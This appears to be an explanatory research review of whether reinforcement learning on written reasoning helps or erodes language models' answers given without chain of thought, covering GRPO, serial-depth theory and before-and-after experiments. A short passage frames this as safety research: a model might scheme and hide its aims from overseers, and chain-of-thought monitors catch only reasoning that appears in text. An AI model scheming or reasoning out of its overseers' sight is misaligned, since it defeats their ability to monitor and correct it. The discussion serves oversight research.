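# Does reinforcement learning for reasoning improve or erode models' answers without written reasoning?

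## The question, and three ways to take written reasoning away

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and each update makes the successful attempts more likely. This training greatly improves performance on hard mathematics and programming when the model writes out its working. But the same model can also answer without it, and the effect of the training on those answers is much less obvious. The training might improve them, since the model has had a lot of practice at mathematics, or erode them, if the model has come to depend on the written working.

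### Tokens, passes and reasoning training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each token, it runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, in what is called a forward pass. Qwen3-8B, a small open model used in several of the experiments, has 36 layers. A longer prompt gives the pass more to process in parallel but adds no layers, so the serial depth, the number of steps that can happen one after another, stays the same (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026, *Ceiling of a Task*). An ordinary model can add serial steps only by writing a token and reading it back in. If it writes 500 tokens of working before its answer, it makes 500 passes, each of which can build on the tokens already written.

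That written working is called a chain of thought. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, defines reasoning in language models as producing intermediate steps before a final answer, so reasoning in this sense is visible in the text. A model may also work things out in its activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. This is called opaque reasoning because nobody can read the activations directly.

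Reasoning training, as the term is used from here on, means reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers reached through a long chain of thought. The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used it on a much larger scale, as it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in DeepSeek's case. A simple program checks each final answer against the known solution and gives it a reward. Each response then gets a score, its "advantage":

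advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest, within limits that keep any single update small. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. If all 16 responses are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

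In the basic version of this procedure in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of a response receives the same advantage, so the working gets the same credit as the final answer, including any digressions on the way to a correct result. The training template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, instructed the model to reason first and answer afterwards, and the model received a second reward for keeping to that format. It therefore practised only answers that followed a chain of thought. Any change in its answers without written reasoning was a side effect, which carried over because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

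With written reasoning, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, while its responses grew steadily longer.

Some models that people call reasoning models have not been through this process. DeepSeek also released smaller "distilled" models, made by training existing models to imitate R1's written output. Raschka points out that this step involved no reinforcement learning for reasoning. Distilled models take little compute to run and researchers test them often, but a result on one of them is only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning does.

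### One problem under four conditions

In an invented word problem, a school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils, gives 5 pencils to each of 63 pupils, and splits the rest equally among 3 classrooms. The model must find how many pencils each classroom gets, which is 31. A tester can let the model write out its full reasoning, or take the written reasoning away in three ways.

| Condition | What the model has written before the answer | What is left to work out |
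|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | "17 × 24 = 408. 63 × 5 = 315. 408 − 315 = 93. 93 ÷ 3 = 31. Check: 3 × 31 + 315 = 408." | Nothing; 31 is there to copy |
| Truncated reasoning | "17 × 24 = 408. 63 × 5 = 315." The tester stops it here. | A subtraction and a division |
| No-thinking mode | An empty thinking block, then in the visible reply: "There are 408 pencils. The pupils take 315, which leaves 93, and a third of 93 is 31." | Nothing; 31 is there to copy |
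| Immediate answer | Nothing | The whole problem |

Reasoning is easy to truncate. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) let a model write until it reaches a token limit, close the thinking block if it is still open, and insert the words "Final Answer:" to make the model answer. But a model that answers correctly after truncation may simply be copying a result it had already written. When He and colleagues kept the first half of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME problems, accuracy was 33%, but the kept half already stated the answer on 38% of the problems.

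Despite the name, models in no-thinking mode still work through problems in their visible replies. Many recent models are hybrids, which can run with or without a thinking block. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for Qwen3, the software inserts a thinking block that is already closed and empty, and the model continues from there. Ma and colleagues got the same effect on a distilled model by filling in the block with one sentence saying, in effect, that the thinking was finished. Neither method prevents the model from reasoning in its reply. Ma and colleagues' no-thinking replies contained step-by-step solutions, and used between 2.0 and 5.1 times fewer tokens than full thinking. On 90 AIME problems, Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's no-thinking replies averaged 2,700 tokens. After they gave the model further reinforcement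 learning in that mode, the average was 7,200.

So a good score in no-thinking mode shows that a model can answer well without a long exploratory search and its backtracking, but not that it can answer well without writing out its reasoning. The two findings are easy to confuse, and a headline about models that "don't need to think" is usually based on the first.

Only the immediate answer isolates what happens before the model writes any text. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) has one of the cleaner protocols. The prompt begins with ten solved examples, each a problem followed by a bare answer, and asks for just the number, with "no explanation, no words, no reasoning". Where the model's provider allows it, Greenblatt also starts the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next thing it produces has to be the answer. A long number can take more than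 one token, and hence more than one pass through the model, but there is no room for written working. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds a control by using the same examples with and without a chain of thought, removing only the reasoning for the immediate-answer version. Otherwise, a difference in scores might come from the choice of examples.

A model's accuracy when it answers immediately depends on the prompt. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, went from 45% to 51% on competition problems when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 before the answer, or repeated the problem five times. Neither addition contains any working, but both give the model more positions to compute over in parallel, and it makes some use of them. Comparisons of a model before and after training therefore have to use the same prompt.

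Memorisation is a worse problem, because if test problems leak into the training data, immediate answers will improve even if reasoning does not. On the usual public sets, including past AIME papers, Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90% with no working and did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, as one would expect if it had seen the answers. Greenblatt compiled 907 more obscure problems instead, and on these the success rate fell with difficulty.

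### Erosion and dependence

We can state the question using four accuracies, all measured on the same problems. D0 and D1 are a model's accuracy with immediate answers (D for direct) before and after reasoning training, and C0 and C1 are its accuracy with a written chain of thought before and after. DeepSeek's 15.6% and 77.9% are C0 and C1, and don't give D0 or D1. Greenblatt's results give D1 and C1: on the 907 problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% with immediate answers and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Without D0 and C0, we can't tell whether training widened this 45-point gap.

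Suppose that before training, a model gets 20% of a set of problems right with immediate answers and 45% with written reasoning. After training, it gets 24% and 80%. Its immediate answers have improved by 4 percentage points, but the gap between the two ways of answering has more than doubled, from 25 points to 56.

Did training improve or erode the model's answers without written reasoning? On these numbers it improved them. Yet someone who looked only at the finished model would see that it loses 56 points when the text goes away, and might well conclude that training had hollowed it out. There are two separate claims here:

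- **Absolute erosion**: D1 is lower than D0. The model is worse at immediate answers than it used to be.
- **Growing dependence on text**: C1 − D1 is larger than C0 − D0. More of the model's accuracy now rests on what it writes.

Either can occur without the other, as a few more invented cases show.

| D0 → D1 | C0 → C1 | Gap before → after | Erosion? | Growing dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
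| 20 → 24 | 45 → 80 | 25 → 56 | No | Yes |
| 20 → 12 | 45 → 80 | 25 → 68 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 → 40 | 45 → 60 | 25 → 20 | No | No |
| 20 → 12 | 45 → 35 | 25 → 23 | Yes | No |

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) calls this gap "CoT Gain" and reports it in percentage points. He et al. use "load-bearing gap" for a related measure, the accuracy a model loses when a tester replaces its finished chain with something else. Each measure describes a model at one time, so finding the effect of training requires measuring before and after it.

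The choice of task matters at least as much as the choice of name. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with its own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, immediate answers were almost as accurate, except where the question or response contained an equals sign. A test of general knowledge may therefore have hardly any gap for training to widen. A high starting score also distorts the comparison. If C0 is already 90%, C can gain at most 10 points, so any larger gain in D will narrow the gap regardless of what has changed inside the model.

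Flosors can also hide erosion. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) used tasks that need many steps in sequence, on which every capable model scored at chance without its chain. D can't fall below chance, so such a test can't detect erosion. The same study also measured "dependence" in a different sense, by altering individual steps in a chain and checking how far the final answer followed the alteration. On that measure, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters differed by at most 0.03 before and after post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. This is compatible with a growing gap, because a model can follow its written steps as closely as before and still gain much more accuracy from them if the steps have improved.

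One more measure comes up throughout the literature. Accuracy normally means the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, compute

pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) ÷ (n choose k)

and average over the problems. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 answers of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. The measure is useful because training can raise single-try accuracy just by making a model more consistent on problems it could already solve now and then. In that case pass@1 goes up while pass@k at large k hardly moves. For immediate answers it needs some care, because a bare answer is easy to guess. On a question with four options, blind guessing reaches a pass@4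 of 68%.

This matters for safety because an overseer can read a chain of thought but not a forward pass. A model might scheme, pursuing aims that it hides from the people in charge of it. If a plan takes more steps than the model can manage internally, some of it has to appear in text, where a monitor has a chance of catching it. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a proxy, calculated from a model's design, for how much sequential thinking the model could do without putting it into words. D measures how much a trained model actually gets done without writing its reasoning. For judging whether a model could scheme without revealing it in text, the level of D1 matters more than the gap, and a wide gap is not reassuring if D1 is also rising. The gap helps show how much of a model's hardest work has to pass through text that someone could check.

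## How training on written reasoning could change a single forward pass

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights but not its number of layers, so it can change how well the model uses a forward pass but can't make the pass deeper. Redwood Research's proxy for serial depth is the same before and after training. How much training can change immediate answers depends on what a fixed number of layers can do and how close models already are to that limit.

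### What a fixed stack of layers can do

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the steps in one pass. They broke the pass into simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications, and measured the longest chain in which every operation needs the result of the one before. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound for a text of T tokens is

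11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

That comes to 11,522 operations for 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for 131,072, so 128 times as much text adds about 1% to the depth. The increase is small because adding up T numbers in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. One addition or multiplication is far less than a step of reasoning, so the figure doesn't mean that Gemma can do 11,000 steps of algebra without writing anything.

Written tokens get around the limit because each one starts a new pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied which problems a transformer, the standard design for language models, can solve when the number of written steps grows with the length n of the input.

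| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve when they may get wider for longer inputs but not deeper |
| About log n | Slightly more at best. It still can't decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, and any problem that a simple computer solves in about n steps |
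| A fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The first row comes from earlier work, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that essentially all known results agree with it. The differences between the rows depend partly on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

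*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) covers the step counts between the rows. Once a model writes at least n steps for an input of n tokens, increasing the number from n to n^1.01 is enough for it to solve new problems. For a 1,000-token input, that would mean going from 1,000 steps to about 1,072, although the theorem describes growth with input length and doesn't guarantee a gain at any particular length.

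These theorems concern the hardest inputs as input length grows without limit, and they establish only whether suitable weights exist. They don't rule out solving the pencil problem from the previous section in one pass, since it has only four steps and a short text. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that a transformer that could in principle make good use of written steps may never learn to do so.

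The limits are much looser for inputs of realistic length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates that 32 layers are enough to follow any machine with a fixed number of states over 107 symbols, and to decide whether two points are connected in a network of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the figures rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. One general construction guarantees these figures, and training can do better on a particular task. He and colleagues trained small transformers to combine a list of rotations, drawn from the 60 that leave an icosahedron looking the same, and name the result with no written steps. Models with 2 layers kept track of about 8 rotations, those with 4 layers about 30, and those with 8 layers about 110.

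Training can also leave a model far short of the limit set by its depth. He and colleagues repeated the test with a different set of 60 elements, for which a circuit of fixed depth can give the right answer at any length. Without written steps, their models got only 25% right on lists of 128 elements, because they never learned that circuit. A model's immediate answers may therefore be much less accurate than its layers allow, in which case training could improve them without adding layers. Nobody knows the corresponding limit for AIME problems.

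### What the training update contains

Call the question x, the written reasoning z and the final answer y. The model, with weights θ, first samples z with probability π(z | x) and then y with probability π(y | x, z). The reward R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

J(θ) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z) · R(y)

where the sum runs over every possible trace and answer. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. For any probability π, ∇π = π · ∇log π, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Together these give

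∇J = E[ R(y) · ( ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z) ) ]

where E is the average over sampled responses. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) splits its own gradient in the same way, into a reasoning term and an answer term. Both parts break down further, since the model writes one token at a time:

∇J = E[ R(y) · ( Σₜ ∇log π(zₜ | x, z₁…zₜ₋₁) + Σᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x, z, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ) ]

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) has an answer term of this form, in which the probability of each answer token depends on the question, the whole trace and the earlier answer tokens. GRPO replaces R(y) with the advantage and caps the size of each update, but the probabilities still depend on the same text.

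The probability of an immediate answer, π(y | x, no trace), appears in the sum only if the model samples an empty trace. DeepSeek's extra reward for reasoning first made empty traces very unlikely. In the pencil problem, the update from a successful response makes "408" more likely after "17 × 24 =" and "31" more likely after the full working, but it includes no term for writing "31" straight after the question.

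Developers can train immediate answers directly if they choose to. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes a second training prompt that tells the model to give its answer with no preamble or reasoning. The trace is then empty and the update does contain the immediate answer. In pure reasoning training, any effect has to come through the weights that both kinds of answer share. For one small update of size η, the change is approximately

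change in log π(y | x, no trace) ≈ η · ∇log π(y | x, no trace) · ∇J

The second dot is a dot product, which is positive when two directions roughly agree and negative when they conflict. Immediate answers therefore improve if the weight changes that help a model reason in text also favour the correct immediate answer, and get worse if those changes work against it. The formula does not determine the sign, which may well differ from one problem to the next.

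Training with written reasoning sometimes does very little for answers without it. He and colleagues trained small models on the rotation task with a full chain, then trained them further on lists of 32 using GRPO or one of two similar methods. The models scored 71% to 80% with their chains, but only 1.4% to 1.9% when the chains were replaced with filler. Guessing gives 1.7%. Lack of depth can't explain this, because four layers were enough to follow about 30 rotations in one pass when a model was trained to do exactly that. These models had only practised with a chain, and reinforcement learning gave them no detectable ability to do without it. However, they were tiny networks with a single task, whereas a large language model has already had a lot of practice answering questions directly before reinforcement learning begins.

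### How immediate answers could improve

Training on written reasoning could most directly change a single forward pass by giving the model practice at single steps. When a model writes "17 × 24 = 408", it does the multiplication, or at least produces the next digits, within single passes. Reasoning training rewards thousands of these small computations. If they become more reliable, an immediate answer that needs only one of them should too. Longer problems are harder to answer immediately because the model has to complete the steps in sequence within the layers of one pass. If it finishes the multiplication only in its upper layers, it has no layers left to subtract 315 from the result.

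Training could also improve how a model processes the question. At every layer, the activations at a token can draw on those of earlier tokens, so an update that makes a late step of the working more likely also adjusts how the model processes the question hundreds of tokens earlier. Redwood Research points out that training constantly shapes the middle of a transformer in this way to benefit later positions, even though no gradient passes back through the sampled tokens. With the same prompt, the activations over the question are identical whether the model goes on to reason or answers at once, so an immediate answer benefits from any better encoding. But the training shaped that encoding to help the model write a good next step, so it may make 17 × 24 the obvious place to start while containing nothing about 31.

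Mixed training is another possibility. Developers of hybrid models may include some replies without a thinking block in the training data, and if some of those replies are bare answers, the update includes the missing term again. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately does something similar. Its models attempt a task, write a reflection on the feedback and try again. A separate step then trains them to produce the improved attempt without the reflection, so the designers evidently didn't rely on the gains carrying over without that training.

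In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transfer. They use "internalization" to mean a change in a network's weights that lets it carry out the same procedure in far fewer steps. In one task, the model reads a list of numbers and keeps a running total that wraps around at a fixed value, like the hours on a clock. Four-layer transformers first learned to write every intermediate total for lists of 15 to 25 numbers. The researchers then removed the totals from the training text a few at a time, until the model had to give the final one directly. This could work even when the model had fewer layers than the procedure had steps. For a fixed number of parameters, wide networks internalized more reliably than deep ones, which is evidence against each missing step moving into its own layer. The models seem to find shortcuts that do much of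 the computation in parallel.

As the models wrote fewer totals, their accuracy on lists drawn from a different distribution got steadily worse. Tsilivis and colleagues also found that training on a single mixture of long and short chains may be enough for internalization, without a gradual schedule. This is closer to how a developer might train a hybrid model. These experiments all used supervised training on correct chains. They show that models can internalize steps when the training text leaves them out, but they provide little evidence about whether rewarding final answers would have the same effect.

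A length penalty might change what a model computes in a single forward pass. If a developer subtracts a small amount of reward for every token of reasoning, the shorter of two correct responses has the higher advantage, which pushes the model to do more work per token. At first the model can shorten its chains by dropping digressions and repeated checks, which requires no extra computation. It has to merge real steps only after those are gone, so chains can get much shorter before immediate answers change. Merging also has limits. In the rotation task, He and colleagues trained some models to write only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on. Those models all stayed at chance, and only the models that wrote every result solved the task.

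Reinforcement learning on one model might also improve the next model's immediate answers. Developers can add the first model's reasoning traces, or the polished solutions they lead to, to the successor's pretraining data. Pretraining trains a model to predict every token, including an answer that comes directly after its question. A reasoning model that has solved a million problems can supply a million such question-answer pairs. The successor would then give better immediate answers before it had any reinforcement learning of its own, so testing it before and after that training would miss the effect.

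### How they could get worse

The simplest way training on written reasoning could change a single forward pass is by making the model forget. A network stores all its abilities in the same weights, so an update that helps it with long proofs can damage associations its immediate answers rely on. GRPO keeps each update small, but a training run makes thousands of them. The risk of damage depends partly on how far the weights end up from where they started, which researchers have measured.

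A model may also learn to rely on written reasoning rather than compute the answer in a single forward pass. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses one case, the parity task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The pretraining data mixes short replies with a few long ones that work towards the answer. Next-token prediction alone needs enormous amounts of data or computation to learn the task from this mixture. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards lets the model learn it by producing longer responses.

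Training can make a model write out its working more often without making its immediate answers less accurate. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies work through the bits and are always right, and the other 90% are guesses, which are right half the time. In each round, the developer keeps only the correct replies and trains the model to imitate them. The odds of a worked reply double each round, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9, and after five rounds 78% of replies contain working. The guesses are still right half the time, so a tester who forced the model to answer at once would see no loss. Zhu and colleagues found a related effect in practice, where GRPO in no-thinking mode made replies more like those of thinking mode.

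Reasoning training could also do more damage by eroding a model's ability to work out answers without writing. Pretraining text often gives an answer directly after a question, which gives the model some training in starting on the answer while it reads. Once the model always begins its response with a long chain of reasoning, training no longer rewards that early work, and later updates may put the same weights to other uses. The erosion would be worst on the problems where written reasoning is most useful.

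Finally, the model may be out of practice at answering without written reasoning. A thinking block has followed every question throughout its training, so when a prompt demands only a number, the model might start explaining and run out of tokens, or put the answer in the wrong format. Its score would then fall even if it could still do the underlying computation. Solved examples in the prompt, such as the ten that Greenblatt used, should reverse much of this loss.

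### Telling the routes apart

Several of these effects may operate at once, but they would leave different traces.

| Route | What a tester should see |
|---|---|
| Practice at single steps | Immediate answers improve on problems of one or two steps and hardly at all on long ones. Bare sums improve as much as word problems |
| Better encoding of the question | The gain is largest on wordy problems with easy arithmetic. A simple classifier can read more about the solution from activations over the question than it could before |
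| Mixed training | Of two copies of the same base model, the one that also trained on bare answers does better without reasoning |
| Length penalties | Immediate answers start to improve only after chains have become very short, and the gain shrinks on unfamiliar kinds of problem |
| Traces in pretraining | Each new model starts out better than the last, with little change during its own reinforcement learning |
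| Forgetting | Scores fall in many subjects, including those where written reasoning never helped. The loss grows with further training, and solved examples don't undo it |
| Leaving the work to the text | If only the habit has changed, free replies get longer and forced answers are as good as before. If the early work has gone too, forced answers get worse on multi-step problems, and a classifier finds less about the answer in activations over the question |
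| Lack of practice | Many failures are malformed replies. Solved examples or a little fine-tuning on bare answers restore the score |

An average score can hide these changes. If a model improves on two-step problems and gets worse on six-step ones, its overall score may not move, so results broken down by number of steps are much more informative. The weights can also change without moving the score. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model that reasons in activations instead of text. Its accuracy stayed flat throughout reinforcement learning, but the paper concludes from tests before and after that training had reshaped the weights.

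### When reinforcement learning produces thinking at all

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) ask why a model trained only to maximise reward learns to write out reasoning, even though doing so earns no reward in itself.

The analysis starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent in a state s takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A reward k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount γ is just below 1. A "thought MDP" adds a thought state τ and thought actions that change only τ. For a language model, the tokens in the thinking block are the thought actions, and the reward depends only on the reply that follows. The analysis assumes that thought actions have deterministic results, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can reach some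 positive reward from any state.

Under these assumptions, the best possible policy never takes thought actions. A policy that takes k thought actions before acting could take the same action immediately and receive the same reward k steps sooner, which would multiply the discounted reward by 1/γᵏ.

Thinking can still be worthwhile for an agent that hasn't reached the best policy. Let v(s, τ) be the reward the agent can expect from state s with thought τ. Hanna and Corrado prove that an improvement step replaces an ordinary action with a thought only if the new thought state τ′ has a higher value, v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ), so the agent must already behave better after the thought than before it. In their example, an agent on a line of ten squares initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, it switches to the good state and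 then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is near the goal. After ten, it walks straight to the goal from every square without thinking.

If reasoning training works this way, written reasoning is a temporary aid, and immediate answers eventually become as good as those given after written reasoning. Whether it does depends on how closely language models match the assumptions.

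Hanna and Corrado tested one condition, that thinking raises the expected reward, by having 11 open models add five four-digit numbers. The "no thinking" prompts contained only the addition problem, while the "thinking" prompts also supplied the partial sums, so that a single addition remained. On 1,000 prompts of each kind, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 7.2% without the partial sums and from 28.5% to 96.1% with them. Qwen2.5-7B went from 5.1% to 96.1%. Accuracy without the partial sums fell as the Qwen2.5 models got larger, from 7.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.9% at 14 billion.

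The gap is very large, but the experimenters supplied the correct partial sums themselves. The test therefore shows that the models can use good working, but not how often they would write it. The "no thinking" prompts also didn't stop a model from writing some working before it answered, so those scores aren't strictly for immediate answers. Hanna and Corrado ran no reinforcement learning on these models.

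The prediction that thinking eventually disappears also depends on conditions that reasoning training doesn't meet. The agent on the line can store any action for any square, so it can always represent the best policy. A transformer has a fixed depth, so for a long enough serial problem there may be no weights that produce the right answer without written reasoning. The improvement step in the theory also compares every action in every state, whereas a language model learns only from the responses it samples. If the model always reasons first, training never tests its immediate answers.

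The argument that the best policy never thinks also depends on the discount. It fails when γ equals 1, because a delayed reward is then worth as much as an immediate one. DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero, which covered correctness and format, likewise didn't penalize delay. A length penalty would restore the incentive to answer sooner. At the example's discount of 0.9 per step, Qwen2.5-7B's advantage from the partial sums would disappear after 28 tokens.

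Hanna and Corrado's own experiment with a neural network produced a result between the two extremes. They pre-trained a small transformer to walk to either of two corners of a grid, each with its own signal, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to visit both in order. The agent could output the signals as thoughts. The share of its actions that were thoughts fell from about 30% to about 15% and stayed there, although the theoretical best was zero. At 15%, the agent had roughly two thoughts per episode, one for each corner.

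## Immediate answers before and after reasoning training

The theory leaves open whether reasoning training helps or harms immediate answers. The obvious test is to make the same model answer the same problems immediately, before and after the training, and compare D0 with D1. Very few published results come close to this. The closest either report scores from several points in training but not from the start, or include the start but mostly used a different kind of training. Several studies that look relevant measured answers with reasoning left on.

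### Which models make a fair pair

Comparing two models is fair if they had the same training until reinforcement learning began. Successive frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, don't make a reliable comparison because their pretraining may also differ.

| Earlier model | Later model | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |
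| DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1 | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B-Preview | Reinforcement learning only |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning only |

The models in the first two rows were trained differently. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 had a "cold start" of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, according to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. Such examples can include short replies with no reasoning. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of whether reasoning models know when they are right, reports that DeepSeek's distilled models learned from 800,000 examples, of which 200,000 were not reasoning problems. If some of these were questions followed by bare answers, the fine-tuning trained the models to answer immediately, and it would be wrong to credit reinforcement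 learning for the resulting improvement in a before-and-after comparison.

The last two rows avoid this problem because the earlier model had already been through the fine-tuning. *Thinking Out Loud* chose DeepCoder and Skywork-OR1 for that reason, although it used them to study confidence. The open model Olmo 3 could supply another pair, since its developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. There don't seem to be published immediate-answer scores for both models in any of these pairs.

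### Competition mathematics

He and colleagues ran the experiment closest to one that would answer this question. They trained Qwen3 models further with GRPO on mathematics problems, after removing any that shared wording with their test sets, and tested the checkpoints on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. To get an immediate answer, they emptied and closed the thinking block, started the reply with "Final Answer:" and an opening bracket, and blocked the token that would let the model start thinking again, so the model had to write its answer next.

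These are the checkpoints that they rewarded for correct answers:

| Model | Training step | Problems tested | With written reasoning | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 64 | 89.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 64 | 95.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 425 | 500 | 57.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 500 | 85.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 255 | 500 | 78.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 110 | 500 | 87.4% | 34.0% |

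None of these models has a D0 because there is no score for step 0. Even a step 0 score would be a limited "before" measurement, because Qwen3 models could already reason at length when this training began.

Between steps 45 and 255, the 8-billion-parameter model's immediate answers got 3 points worse and its answers with written reasoning got 7 points worse, narrowing the gap from 55 points to 51. The model therefore doesn't appear to have become more dependent on written reasoning. But this run is weak evidence about successful training, because reasoning training is supposed to improve answers with written reasoning, and here they got worse.

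The fall is also small enough to be noise. He and colleagues recorded four attempts at each problem, but with the chain emptied, the model received the same prompt each time and always chose the most probable next token. All four attempts therefore produce the same answer, so the real sample is 500 problems and the margin of error is about 4 points either way. The 4-billion-parameter model fell further, from about 30% to 22%, but its first two checkpoints were tested on only 64 problems, where the margin is about 11 points.

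A control in the same experiment also indicates how noisy these scores are. He and colleagues trained two base models with random rewards, unrelated to whether answers were right. Over six checkpoints each, up to step 300, the accuracy of immediate answers stayed between 26.6% and 27.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base and between 30.0% and 33.6% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Accuracy can evidently vary by 3 points without the model learning any mathematics.

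A few hundred steps of GRPO did not visibly improve immediate answers to competition problems and may have made them slightly worse. A large effect in either direction looks unlikely for these models with this amount of training. Frontier developers train for much longer, so it is hard to say how far the result extends to their models.

One unusual checkpoint, a copy of Qwen3-8B trained for 285 steps with random rewards, scored 32.5% on 200 problems whether or not it could see its own reasoning, and the correct answer never appeared in that reasoning. The training had apparently destroyed its ability to write useful reasoning while leaving its immediate answers about as accurate as those of the other 8-billion-parameter checkpoints.

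There is also some indirect evidence from puzzles. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, such as rearranging a matrix or solving a geometry problem. Before and after training, it measured how much the model's final answer depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at every possible point and averaging the effect. After training, the score was below 0.1 on 18 of the tasks, which is close to no dependence. Where accuracy on such a task had risen, the answers the model could give with little or no reasoning had probably improved too. But the score can't replace a test with no reasoning at all, because it is an average, and a model that always settled its answer within the first tenth of its reasoning would also get 0.1 or less.

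For plain arithmetic, there seems to be no comparable pair. Hanna and Corrado's addition test involved no training.

### The next action in an agent task

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, tracked immediate answers across training checkpoints. Their models act as agents that do simulated household chores, run simulated science experiments, or choose which software function to call. Normally, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes its reasoning, and then names its next action. To get an immediate action, the researchers started the model's reply with the tag that usually comes just before an action.

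Immediate actions and reasoned actions became more accurate in parallel. On whole household tasks that the agents had not trained on, the gap in success between the two modes (C − D) stayed roughly flat. Accuracy without reasoning (D) rose, so training neither eroded immediate actions nor made the agents more dependent on written reasoning.

Every action in the training data came after some reasoning, so any improvement in immediate actions had to carry over through the shared weights. Immediate actions did improve, by a fairly large amount. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which are long and often leave little doubt about the next step. If the history shows that the agent has just picked up a tomato and the goal is to put a cool tomato in the microwave, the options are limited. During training, a model can learn to read the action from the prompt even when its own reasoning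 is also available.

A second experiment supports this explanation. For 30% of the training examples, the researchers trained the model only on the reasoning and not on the action, which removed the answer term from the gradient in the previous section. The gap between the two modes generally widened in the household and science settings, while results for function calls were mixed. This suggests that the carry-over came more from practice at producing the final action than from practice at reasoning.

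However, the accuracy curves come from supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues also trained with GRPO for 200 steps and report a similar trend on a related test, in which they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different action. Later checkpoints more often kept the action that the prompt alone would have produced. This test measures whether the model follows the prompt or the replaced reasoning, and a model could follow its prompt more closely without its immediate actions improving.

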